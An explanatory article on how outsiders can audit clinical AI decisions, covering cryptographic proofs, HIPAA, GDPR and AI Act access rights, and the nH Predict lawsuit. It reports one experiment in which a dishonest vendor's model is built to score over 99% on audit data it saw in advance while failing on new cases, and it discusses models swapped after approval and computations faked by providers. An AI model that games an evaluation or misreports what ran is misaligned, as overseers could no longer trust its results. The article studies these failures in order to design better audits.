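# Checking clinical AI decisions without exposing patient records or the model's parameters

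## What has to be checked, and why is it hard to show?

Hospitals and insurers use artificial intelligence to suggest diagnoses, recommend treatments, write up visits, choose billing codes and decide whether a health plan will pay for care. Most of these systems are models, which are programs whose outputs depend on numbers called parameters. A developer sets the parameters by training the model on large collections of past cases. When a model has influenced a decision, people outside the hospital and the company that sold the model may need to check what happened. These auditors could include an insurer that doubts a bill, a patient who contests a refusal, a regulator that inspects a product or a court that has to assign blame. Their task is hard because the evidence is in the patient's record and the model's parameters, and the people who hold these usually have good reasons, and often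 legal duties, to keep them confidential.

Cryptographic methods can prove facts about hidden data, but whether they help depends on the fact. A single clinical decision involves several facts that need proving.

### One diagnosis, five parties

A woman gives birth in a hospital and loses blood. The hospital runs a vendor's model on her record, and the model outputs a suggested extra diagnosis of anemia caused by the bleeding. A doctor is supposed to confirm it. The hospital then adds the diagnosis to its claim, which raises the amount, and her insurer has to decide whether to pay it.

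The sum is larger because of how American insurers pay for hospital stays. Each admission falls into a diagnosis-related group, which largely determines the payment. A secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication can move the admission into a better-paid tier, as Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, an analysis of Blue Cross Blue Shield claims. The higher payment reflects the extra care such patients usually need, but payment can rise even when the care stays the same.

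*Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic case, in which a hospital proves an AI diagnosis to a patient and an insurer while keeping both the record and the model hidden. The patient wants to know that the diagnosis is correct, and the insurer has to process the claim. In the paper, the model belongs to the hospital. If the hospital buys the model instead, the case also involves a vendor that wants to keep it secret, and often a regulator that approved it.

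| Party | Knows | Wants | Wants hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Her history and symptoms, little about the model | A correct diagnosis and a paid bill | Whatever in her record has no bearing on the claim |
| Hospital | The record, the model's output, what its doctors did | Payment, and a defense if the diagnosis proves wrong | The record, and often its internal reviews |
| Vendor | The parameters, the training data, which version is live | Sales and continued approval | The parameters and the training data |
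| Insurer | The claim, past claims, its own payment rules | To pay only for conditions the patient had | How it picks the claims it questions |
| Regulator | What the vendor submitted for approval | A product in use that matches the approved one | Confidential files that companies gave it |

A lot of money depends on cases like this. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose member companies insure over 100 million people, estimated that more intense hospital billing added $942 million in costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023, and blamed AI tools (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). It argues that diagnoses rose but the matching treatments did not. The earlier analysis by Wennberg and colleagues shows this pattern for the anemia in our case. At the hospitals where coding of this anemia grew fastest, the share of maternity admissions with the diagnosis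 rose from 4.0% in spring 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while the share with a blood transfusion rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The difference is suggestive, but a milder case may need only iron, which a count of transfusions misses.

Hospitals and vendors interpret the same numbers differently. Vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, says in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that patients are older and sicker and that hospitals have legal duties to code correctly. Shawn Stack of HFMA, the association of hospital finance managers, adds that many of the tools pick out conditions that were already in the record. Razia Hashmi, the insurers' vice president of clinical affairs, told reporters that "there may be an element of correct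 coding there", but called inflated coding more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Billing data alone cannot settle this, because a rise in coded anemia looks the same whether hospitals used to miss the condition or now report it where it is absent. Distinguishing the two requires checking the patient records.

### Six claims

"The AI got it right" is too vague to check. It combines six claims, and any one of them can be false while the other five are true.

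1. The input was authentic. Suppose the hemoglobin value in the record came from another woman's blood sample. Our patient happens to be anemic too, so the diagnosis is right, but the evidence for it is not hers.
2. The approved model ran. Suppose the vendor had swapped in a newer version without telling anyone. The new version is just as good, but no regulator has looked at it.
3. The model's output was computed correctly. Suppose the server cut the calculation short to save money and landed on the right diagnosis by luck.
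4. The model performs well and fairly across patients. Suppose it is right about this woman and regularly misses the same condition in women of another ethnic group.
5. The advice was medically sound for this patient. Suppose her hemoglobin is low because fluid from a drip diluted her blood. A model that is right about most patients is wrong about her, and the reviewing doctor misses it as well.
6. The promised human review took place. Suppose a doctor approved fifty suggestions in one minute without opening a record, and this one was correct.

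How often failures happen in practice is much better known for some of the claims than for others. For the claim that the input is authentic, the evidence is experimental. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test in which 17 radiologists looked at X-rays, half of them genuine and half AI-generated. Before the researchers revealed the purpose, only 41% of the radiologists noticed anything artificial. Once warned, they told real from fake 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the fakes came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* warns that a person could turn their own normal chest X-ray into a plausible diseased one to support a false insurance claim, although the study did not look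 at actual fraud.

Software that changes after approval is a documented problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions, LLC* (2026) is a warning letter to the maker of a patient monitor that detects irregular heartbeats. *A note too far* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, gives the history. The agency cleared the product in July 2022. Three months later the company added a function for silencing alarms, having concluded in its own written assessment that the change needed no new clearance. The agency disagreed, but only after an inspection in February 2026. In 2023 it had raised a similar objection to iRhythm's changes to the algorithm in a wearable heart monitor. Neither case involved a retrained AI model, and Innolitics found none that did among the agency's 3,612 published warning letters, though this may only mean that inspections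 lag years behind the products.

Concern about incorrect computation is based more on providers' incentives than on known incidents. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a customer who sends data to an outside service cannot tell whether the answer came from the declared computation. The provider might have made up the answer, taken a shortcut or used a different model.

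Optum's widely used tool for finding patients who needed extra care is a well-known example of uneven performance. It picked out too few Black patients, even when they were equally sick (Yang, 2026, *FairCare Verification Offers a Human-Centered Path for AI in Medicaid*). A model trained in one hospital system may also do worse in another with different patients and staffing. No single patient's file would reveal either problem.

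At least one audit has checked whether the anemia diagnosis was medically sound. A Blue Cross Blue Shield plan, quoted by Wennberg and colleagues, noticed that one hospital system's use of the diagnosis code had risen from 2.9% of maternity admissions to 23.5% between 2022 and 2024. The plan reviewed maternity cases with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. However, the plan was also paying the bills, had picked an extreme outlier, and does not give the number of cases. The report also doesn't show that an AI tool proposed those codes.

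Human review is hard to verify mostly because outsiders cannot see it. Yang writes that in Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes, patients, clinicians and regulators often cannot tell whether meaningful human oversight occurred. The American Hospital Association (AHA) similarly complains that some commercial insurers use automated rules to cut payments without reading the medical documentation, and then often reverse the cuts on appeal.

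### Why not open the files, or take the vendor's word?

An auditor who held the full record and all the parameters could rerun the model and ask a doctor to read the chart. But privacy law limits what the hospital may pass on, and a maternity record may include a psychiatric history or an earlier pregnancy that has nothing to do with anemia. Copied records can also leak. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists recent cases. The Chinese company DeepSeek left a database of over a million log entries, including chat histories, open to anyone, and data brokers reportedly sold searchable chatbot transcripts that included patient information typed in by healthcare workers. None of these leaks came from an audit, but an audit that copies records adds another place they could leak from.

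The vendor objects to sharing the model's parameters because a competitor who obtained the file containing them would have the product without paying to train it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 work on outside assessment of AI companies, describes full access to a model's parameters as allowing the deepest technical analysis but also requiring the strongest protection of intellectual property.

Even full disclosure of the model's parameters and the patient's chart would not show whether the hospital's server was using those parameters on the day of the birth, or whether the doctor opened the chart before clicking.

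Trusting the vendor is easier than checking but riskier, partly because vendors use the promise of revenue to sell these tools. Wennberg and colleagues note that one company advertises a five-to-one return on its coding software from the first day, and another says its software for recording visits brings in an extra $13,000 per clinician a year. A vendor can also make an honest mistake. The maker of the heart monitor assessed its change in writing, and the regulator rejected one answer in the assessment. Yang proposes a compromise in which vendors publish a system's inputs, intended use, limits and test results for different groups of patients, but keep the code secret. That would help with the fourth claim, but an insurer still couldn't use it to determine which model ran on one woman's record.

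### Proving something about hidden data

A *commitment* is the digital version of a sealed envelope. The hospital feeds the record and a fresh random number into a public formula and gives the insurer the short string that comes out. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) name two properties of this string in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. It is hiding, which means it reveals nothing about the record, and binding, which means the hospital cannot, in practice, find a different record that fits the same string. Medical data are easy to guess, so without the random number an insurer could run every plausible hemoglobin value through the formula and see which one matched. A vendor can commit to its model's parameters in the same way when a regulator approves them. If the vendor later switched to another model, the new parameters would not match the string.

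A *digital signature*, as Chiesa and colleagues describe it, uses a pair of keys. The holder of the secret key attaches a code to a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid code for a new message. A laboratory could sign each hemoglobin result as it leaves the machine. The signature would then show that the result came from that laboratory and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the blood came from the right woman.

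In a *zero-knowledge proof*, one party, the *prover*, convinces another, the *verifier*, that a statement is true, and the verifier learns nothing else. For example, suppose a man has a red scarf and a green one, otherwise identical, and his color-blind friend suspects that they are the same color. She holds one in each hand, puts both behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. He then says whether she swapped them. If the scarves were the same color, he could only guess, and he would be right half the time. His chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row would be (1/2)^20, less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince her that the colors differ, but she still doesn't know which scarf is red, because he has only told her whether she swapped them, which she already knew.

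Cryptographers use *soundness* to mean that a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing.

In the anemia case, the vendor or the hospital would be the prover and the insurer would be the verifier. The prover has to show that some record *x* fits the hospital's commitment, that some parameters *θ* fit the commitment the regulator approved, and that *f*(*x*, *θ*) = *y*, where *f* is the calculation that produces the diagnosis *y*. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a similar service, in which the provider publishes a fingerprint of its parameters once and then sends a proof with every result. The customer of such a service usually supplies *x* and so knows what it contains, but the insurer does neither. The proof therefore shows the insurer that the approved parameters were used and that the calculation was done correctly, but not that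 the record is genuine, since a forged record can fit a commitment just as well.

Soundness also covers only the exact statement being proved. Luck and colleagues took the role of a dishonest vendor who had seen the auditor's test data in advance, and built a model that scored over 99% on those data but under 30% on new cases of the same kind. A proof of the first score would be valid, but an insurer who took it as proof of the fourth claim would be badly misled.

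Medical soundness is harder to put into a formula. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of an employer who needs to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights. The employer should not see the worker's medical records, but answering the question requires a physician's judgment about them.

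## What does the law let an outsider see?

American and European law give outsiders far more access to a patient's record than to a vendor's model. A patient can get nearly all of her own record, and insurers and regulators can get the parts they need for their work. Only a few regulators can demand to look inside a model, and they usually must keep what they find secret.

| Outsider | Access to the record | Access to the model |
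|---|---|---|
| Patient | Nearly all of her own | Reasons for some decisions, but no general right to the parameters |
| Insurer | What it needs to decide on payment | Whatever the hospital or vendor agrees to |
| Regulator | What its inquiry requires | Technical files, test results and sometimes code, under a duty of secrecy |
| Independent auditor | What the patient or hospital releases, or data approved for research | Whatever the vendor agrees to |

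### Patients and insurers in the United States

The main federal privacy law for American medical records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its regulations apply to health plans and to nearly all hospitals and doctors. They entitle a patient to a copy of her medical and billing records, and of anything else the hospital uses to make decisions about her. The hospital has 30 days to respond and can extend the deadline once, by another 30 days. The main exceptions are a therapist's separately kept psychotherapy notes and material the hospital compiled for a lawsuit.

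In the anemia case, the woman could get her hemoglobin results, the doctor's notes and the bill. She could also get the model's suggestion, if the hospital used it to reach the diagnosis. She could show all of this to an expert of her choice, so she is better placed than most outsiders to check whether the advice was medically sound. She has no similar right to the model's parameters, because they are not information about her. Hospitals also generally treat the log of who opened her chart, and for how long, as outside her right of access, though it would be the best evidence of whether a doctor really reviewed the suggestion.

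HIPAA lets the hospital send records to her insurer for payment without asking her. But the *minimum-necessary rule* requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to send only what the purpose calls for, and the insurer must limit its requests in the same way. The hospital needs a specific justification to send an entire record. For the anemia claim, the insurer could reasonably ask for the blood results and the notes from the birth, but not for a psychiatric history. However, the hospital may take the insurer's word that a request is the minimum necessary, if relying on it is reasonable.

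A rule in the Federal Register will soon make the exchange of these documents more uniform. It sets standards for the records that hospitals attach to claims and for electronic signatures on them. The rule took effect on May 26, 2026, and organizations have until May 26, 2028 to comply. Neither this rule nor the rest of HIPAA gives an insurer a right to examine the hospital's model.

When the insurer runs the model, the patient and her doctor become the outsiders. This can happen in *prior authorization*, where the insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. If the patient has insurance through an employer, a Labor Department regulation entitles her to the documents relevant to a denial and to any internal rule, guideline, protocol or "similar criterion" that the plan relied on. It is unclear whether a model's parameters count as such a criterion.

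Medicaid plans already have to give reasons for a denial, but Yang argues that a stock phrase such as "not medically necessary" is not enough when an algorithm has shaped the decision. He wants the denial notice to name the main factors and the information that could change the outcome.

### What American regulators can inspect

Regulators can get patient records without the patient's consent. HIPAA's health-oversight exception allows hospitals and insurers to give records to public agencies and their contractors for audits, inspections and investigations that the law authorizes. Access to models varies more, depending on the kind of product and who uses it.

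California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers AI that health insurers use to review whether care is medically necessary. The tool must consider the patient's own clinical history and cannot rely solely on data about groups. Only a licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. The insurer must also let state regulators inspect the tool. Maryland passed a similar law in 2025 that lets its insurance commissioner inspect these tools. A 2025 Texas law lets that state's insurance commissioner audit these systems at any time and forbids using them, even in part, to make denials.

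These laws give patients and doctors no right to inspect anything. They also do not specify what an inspection includes, so a regulator might expect to examine the parameters while the insurer offers a demonstration and a folder of policies. The laws also leave out many people. Federal law prevents states from regulating employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly, and these employers cover most Americans insured through work. States have little authority over Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the standard public program for older people. A new federal law could narrow the states' role further. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF, noted in May that Congress was considering AI legislation.

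Inspectors also have to know what to ask for, so the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate, is developing a set of questionnaires called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Exhibit A measures how much an insurer uses AI. Exhibits B to D cover how the company governs its systems, which models carry high risk and what data they use.

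Regulators in 12 states began a trial of the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool in March 2026, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). Minutes from the NAIC (2026) show that they use it in examinations of insurers' finances and market conduct, and in more general inquiries. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warns companies that a request amounts to an early examination, and that their answers may influence what regulators look at later.

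In July 2026, the NAIC working group was still revising the tool. It planned to survey the participating companies until September 30 and produce two more drafts before its autumn meeting, which it had earlier named as a possible date for adoption. The states in the trial rely on their existing examination powers to keep the answers confidential, according to the group's February minutes, so patients would not normally see the questionnaire their insurer filled in. The answers are also the company's own account of its systems. They could help a regulator decide where to look, but they could not show which model handled a particular request.

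The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed view of the models it regulates. A company that wants to sell diagnostic software as a medical device files a description of the software, its design, a risk analysis and test results. The agency's 2023 guidance on device software does not call for the source code, so even the FDA may never have a copy of the model.

Most of what the FDA holds stays confidential. Its regulations exempt trade secrets and confidential commercial information from public-records requests. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also makes it a crime for an official to reveal a trade secret obtained through the agency's main review and inspection powers. Officials may share it within the health department, with Congress, and with courts in cases brought under the Act, but these exceptions don't cover an insurer in a billing dispute or a patient suing for malpractice.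 These outsiders can usually read a public summary of the evidence behind the clearance. The summary helps them check the claim that the model performs well across patients, but not a claim about one patient's result.

The FDA has no file for some products. In 2016 Congress removed software for administrative work, including billing, from the legal definition of a medical device. If the vendor sold the anemia model only as a billing tool, there might be no approved version to compare it with.

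### The label that hospitals are losing

A hospital that buys a model is partly an outsider too, because the vendor holds the parameters and the test results. Under a federal rule, hospitals automatically received some of this information for almost two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies software for electronic health records, issued the rule. Certification is voluntary for software makers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs.

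The first of the two rules that matter here, HTI-1, dates from 2024, and ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) reproduces the relevant text. From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, had to provide 31 facts about the tool, called *source attributes*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay by a physician, describes what they covered:

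- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it was meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it, and how well it performed
- plans for maintaining and monitoring it

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary from a health technology association, says that users had to be able to reach this information in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The label did not include the model's parameters, and it went to the software's users, not to patients or insurers. But it gave hospitals a written record of the vendor's promises, which they could later compare with the tool's actual performance.

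ONC has now abolished the label, often called the AI "model card". It had proposed to drop the label and remove 34 of its program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, drops the label but removes only 14 criteria. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, says the rule was published on October 28, 2026 and that most of it takes effect on December 28. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, adds that to be certified, developers also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools or keep the information about them up to date.

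According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons for removing the label: clinicians rarely opened it during care, compliance discouraged investment, and safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The first reason is plausible but concerns only clinicians. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the label mainly served the hospital staff who choose tools and monitor their safety. The third reason leaves a gap because many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's device review.

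Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts when they sign a contract. A large hospital system may have the bargaining power to get them, while a small rural hospital may not. An insurer or a patient's lawyer who later asks how well a hospital's model performed will depend on what the hospital negotiated.

### Independent auditors in the United States

No general American law entitles a university team, a journalist or a patient group to audit a clinical model. These auditors need permission from someone who already has access. A patient can authorize the release of her own record. A hospital can also hire the auditor, who then becomes a *business associate* under HIPAA, the same status as a vendor that handles patient records for the hospital. Their contract must limit how the auditor uses the records and require safeguards. When the contract ends, the auditor has to return or destroy the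 records if that is feasible. Researchers can also get access in other ways, such as through approval from an ethics board or an agreement to use records stripped of names and most other direct identifiers.

An auditor who is allowed to see patient records still needs the vendor's agreement to see the model, and the vendor can limit what the auditor tests or publishes. The hospital may also be reluctant to pay for findings that an insurer could use against it.

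Yang proposes a way around this problem for Medicaid, where states buy coverage from private plans and can put conditions in the contracts. Each state would set up independent audit teams of nurses, data scientists, lawyers and at least one patient advocate or community health worker. A team would obtain sample cases, the reasons for denials, results for different groups of patients and data on how often staff overrode the system. The data scientists would test the system's accuracy, and the nurses would judge whether its decisions made clinical sense. The team would then publish a scorecard, and the state could suspend a system that failed. Yang estimates that each team would cost $500,000 to $750,000 a year, or about 40 cents per Medicaid member.

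This would test performance and medical soundness better than a questionnaire, because the auditors would look at real cases. It is less clear how it would show which model ran. Yang wants documentation good enough to reconstruct individual decisions. But vendors would keep their code secret, so the auditors would have to ask the vendor to rerun a case and trust that it used the right version.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

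The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives patients in the European Union a similar right to a copy of their data, normally within a month. An insurer that wants someone's health data needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent or a national law, and may collect only what is necessary.

The GDPR goes further than HIPAA on automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but does not specify how much detail that requires or what happens when the logic is a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered both questions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

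A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the company had reached its result, it replied that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR by failing to explain the logic of the check, or at least to justify withholding it. That decision became final, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce it, even though the company had supplied nothing more.

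CK went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert. The expert concluded that CK should receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also concluded that the company should give her a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information. She had good reason to want verification, because the information she had received suggested that her credit was very good, while the actual profile had led the operator to treat her as unable to pay €10 a month.

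In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this by itself. It might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data. In the anemia case, a comparable explanation might be that the model would not have suggested the diagnosis if the patient's hemoglobin had been one gram higher.

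This kind of explanation is more useful to most people than a file of parameters. A patient can check the data about her and dispute the reasoning. But it does not let her rerun the calculation, so she still has to trust that it describes what the model did.

The Court also set out a procedure for trade secrets:

1. The person asks the organization responsible for the decision to explain it.
2. If the organization believes that the answer contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court.
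3. The authority or court examines the information and weighs the person's right of access against the interest in secrecy.
4. It then decides how much the person may see, which can be all of the information or part of it.

The third step has to happen case by case. An Austrian law generally ruled out access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice found this incompatible with the GDPR. The procedure also gives companies some protection, because staff at data protection authorities have a duty of secrecy that continues after they leave the job. For lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, an EU directive lets judges restrict documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The Vienna court asked whether a similar arrangement could work here, but the Court of Justice based its answer on the GDPR instead.

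The main weakness of this right for patients is that it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can count as such a decision if another company relies on it heavily. A hospital will usually reply that a doctor made the diagnosis and the model only advised. Whether the patient can demand an explanation may therefore depend on whether the doctor's review was genuine, which the patient cannot see.

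### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some cases that the GDPR misses. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organization bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human was involved. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include emergency triage, public authorities' decisions on eligibility for health services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. A diagnostic model usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device requiring outside certification, which does not bring it under Article 86. A patient could therefore have a right to an explanation of her place in the emergency queue but not of her diagnosis.

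Article 74 gives regulators much more access. The authorities that supervise products on the market can have full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it, as far as their task requires. They can also see the source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and have already tried testing and auditing with the documentation and data, or found those methods insufficient.

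The Act also lets a *notified body*, an organization that certifies products before sale, examine the trained model and its parameters, but only after all other reasonable ways of checking have failed. As adopted, the Act extends this power to the certification of medical devices. This is one of the few legal provisions anywhere that explicitly let an outsider see a clinical model's parameters.

Article 78 requires everyone involved in these checks to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, and must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. Patients and insurers therefore cannot expect to see the files the regulator saw.

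Article 78 has applied since August 2025, and the Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for Articles 74 and 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A delay would weaken Article 74 in the meantime, because authorities would have fewer duties to check the files against.

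Independent auditors can expect more access to health data in Europe than in the United States. Under the European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, researchers and companies will be able to apply to use health records to test algorithms, including medical AI. They will work with the data inside a secure computing environment and take out only results that contain no personal data. Most of this access starts in March 2029, and the regulation gives applicants no right to a vendor's model.

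### Is confidential access enough?

Letting a judge or regulator examine the record and the model in confidence has some advantages over cryptographic proofs. An inspector who finds something odd can ask another question, call in a doctor to read the chart or interview the engineers, whereas a proof covers only a statement written beforehand. Cryptography also creates no legal rights, so a vendor that can refuse to open its files can also refuse to produce a proof. And CK would not have learned why she was turned down from a proof that Dun & Bradstreet had applied its formula correctly.

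Confidential access can be too slow. CK won a final decision in 2019, and more than five years later the Court of Justice was still explaining what that decision entitled her to. The FDA inspected Nihon Kohden's heart monitor more than three years after the company changed the software. Delays like these may be tolerable when a case sets a precedent, but a patient whose insurer has refused to cover treatment may need an answer within days.

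Confidential inspection is also hard to apply to large numbers of decisions. Each inspection takes the time of people with the right skills and legal authority, so an insurer that doubts thousands of anemia diagnoses cannot ask a court to examine them one by one. Even when officials check, outsiders may not hear about it. Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in WISeR, its trial of AI-assisted prior authorization, but Nonalgorithmic notes that the public learned this only through a records lawsuit.

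The patient also has to trust that the inspector is competent, careful with the files and free of conflicts of interest, usually without seeing the evidence behind the inspector's conclusion. Penalties for breaking confidentiality may deter leaks, but they cannot make leaked information private again.

The inspector, in turn, has to trust the files. In CK's case, the company's account conflicted with the decision that had affected her. A duty of secrecy also would not reveal that a hospital or vendor had handed over a different model from the one it had used. A commitment made at the time of the decision would expose such a switch, but it would take further evidence to prove that the committed parameters produced the result.

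Confidential access therefore works best for a small number of serious disputes, especially those that depend on medical judgment. Proofs are better suited to narrow facts that someone needs to check thousands of times, such as which model ran. The law already allows both. The AI Act lets authorities see source code only after less intrusive methods have proved insufficient, and a proof could be one of those methods. If an insurer could use a proof to resolve its question about a claim, HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule would make it harder to justify asking for the whole record. But that rule requires only reasonable efforts, so a hospital could probably keep sending documents while proofs remained expensive or unfamiliar.

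## What have lawsuits and records requests brought to light?

A patient who sues can get evidence she could not get by asking. Once an American court lets a case go ahead, each side can demand relevant documents and testimony from the other, in a stage called *discovery*. The most detailed example for a clinical AI tool is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a case about a program called nH Predict that began in Minnesota federal court in November 2023. The insurer has had to hand over tens of thousands of pages, but not the program's source code.

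### What nH Predict does

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. His UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, as Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover the later care but denies that it handed such decisions to an algorithm.

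nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages *post-acute care*, the care people need after a hospital stay, for several Medicare Advantage insurers. It began working for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it the following year. The program compares a new patient with earlier ones, about six million of them by Potter's account. It estimates how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much therapy and help at home she will need, how much function she will regain, and how likely she is to return to the hospital.

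The two sides disagree about what happens next. The company's version is in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026):

1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose a date for reviewing whether she still needs to be in the facility.
2. For that review, the coordinator collects the facility's records. The coordinator can extend the stay but cannot end coverage, and refers doubtful cases to a physician.
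3. The physician, called a medical director, compares the patient's records with Medicare's criteria and decides without relying on nH Predict.

About 1,500 coordinators work on these reviews of ongoing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors. The plaintiffs say the estimate is the main factor in how much care a patient gets. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a planning document that both sides filed, they allege that nurses and physicians have to follow the estimate precisely and that nobody reviews the patient as an individual. Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days, and says staff who missed it risked discipline.

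These accounts can be reconciled, because a physician could sign every denial and still be following the estimate if the job rewarded doing so. Even by the company's account, nH Predict influences when a coordinator reviews a case, and therefore when a physician can deny it.

### What the court will and won't decide

The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict since November 2019. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven original claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on those questions. He let the other two proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. Both depend on the statement in members' plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. He later confirmed that the plaintiffs could sue only over broken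 terms in those documents.

Of the six claims an auditor might check, the lawsuit therefore directly tests only the promised human review. The court won't decide whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation or whether nH Predict estimated accurately. If the physicians merely copied the estimates, UnitedHealth may have broken its promise even if every estimate was medically right. The company could win even if the physicians often decided badly, as long as they made each decision themselves.

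### The 90% "error rate"

News reports and social media posts often give nH Predict an error rate of 90%. The figure comes from the plaintiffs, who alleged in the original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that UnitedHealth knew about this error rate and knew that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. According to BenefitsPRO (2023), the complaint based the figure on appeals to federal administrative law judges, who reversed about 90% of such denials.

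That is the reversal rate among the few people who appealed. If an insurer issued 10,000 denials, the complaint's rates would mean that 20 patients appealed and 18 of them won. Nobody would have examined the other 9,980 denials, so the insurer's error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were right, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

People who appeal also differ from people who don't. A patient with a strong case and a helpful doctor is more likely to appeal, which would raise the reversal rate above the true error rate. But the sickest patients may have the best cases and the least energy to appeal, which would lower it. An appeal can also succeed because of documents that the first reviewer never saw. A judge who reverses a denial is ruling on coverage, not on how well nH Predict estimated the length of a stay.

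High reversal rates are a warning sign. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. That is roughly 300,000 reversals, or about one denial in ten, not counting mistaken denials that nobody appealed. These figures cover all types of care and all Medicare Advantage insurers, so they do not isolate the effect of nH Predict.

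### The order of March 9, 2026

By February 2026, UnitedHealth had produced more than 5,500 documents, totaling nearly 55,000 pages. The plaintiffs asked the court to compel it to produce more. UnitedHealth Group agreed that they could investigate how naviHealth used nH Predict for these patients, but called much of the rest of their request a "fishing expedition".

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who handles evidence disputes in the case, ruled on seven categories of requests.

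| Category | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for post-acute care | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017, and all documents that discuss or analyze nH Predict | Documents on other types of facility, and on compliance with general medical standards |
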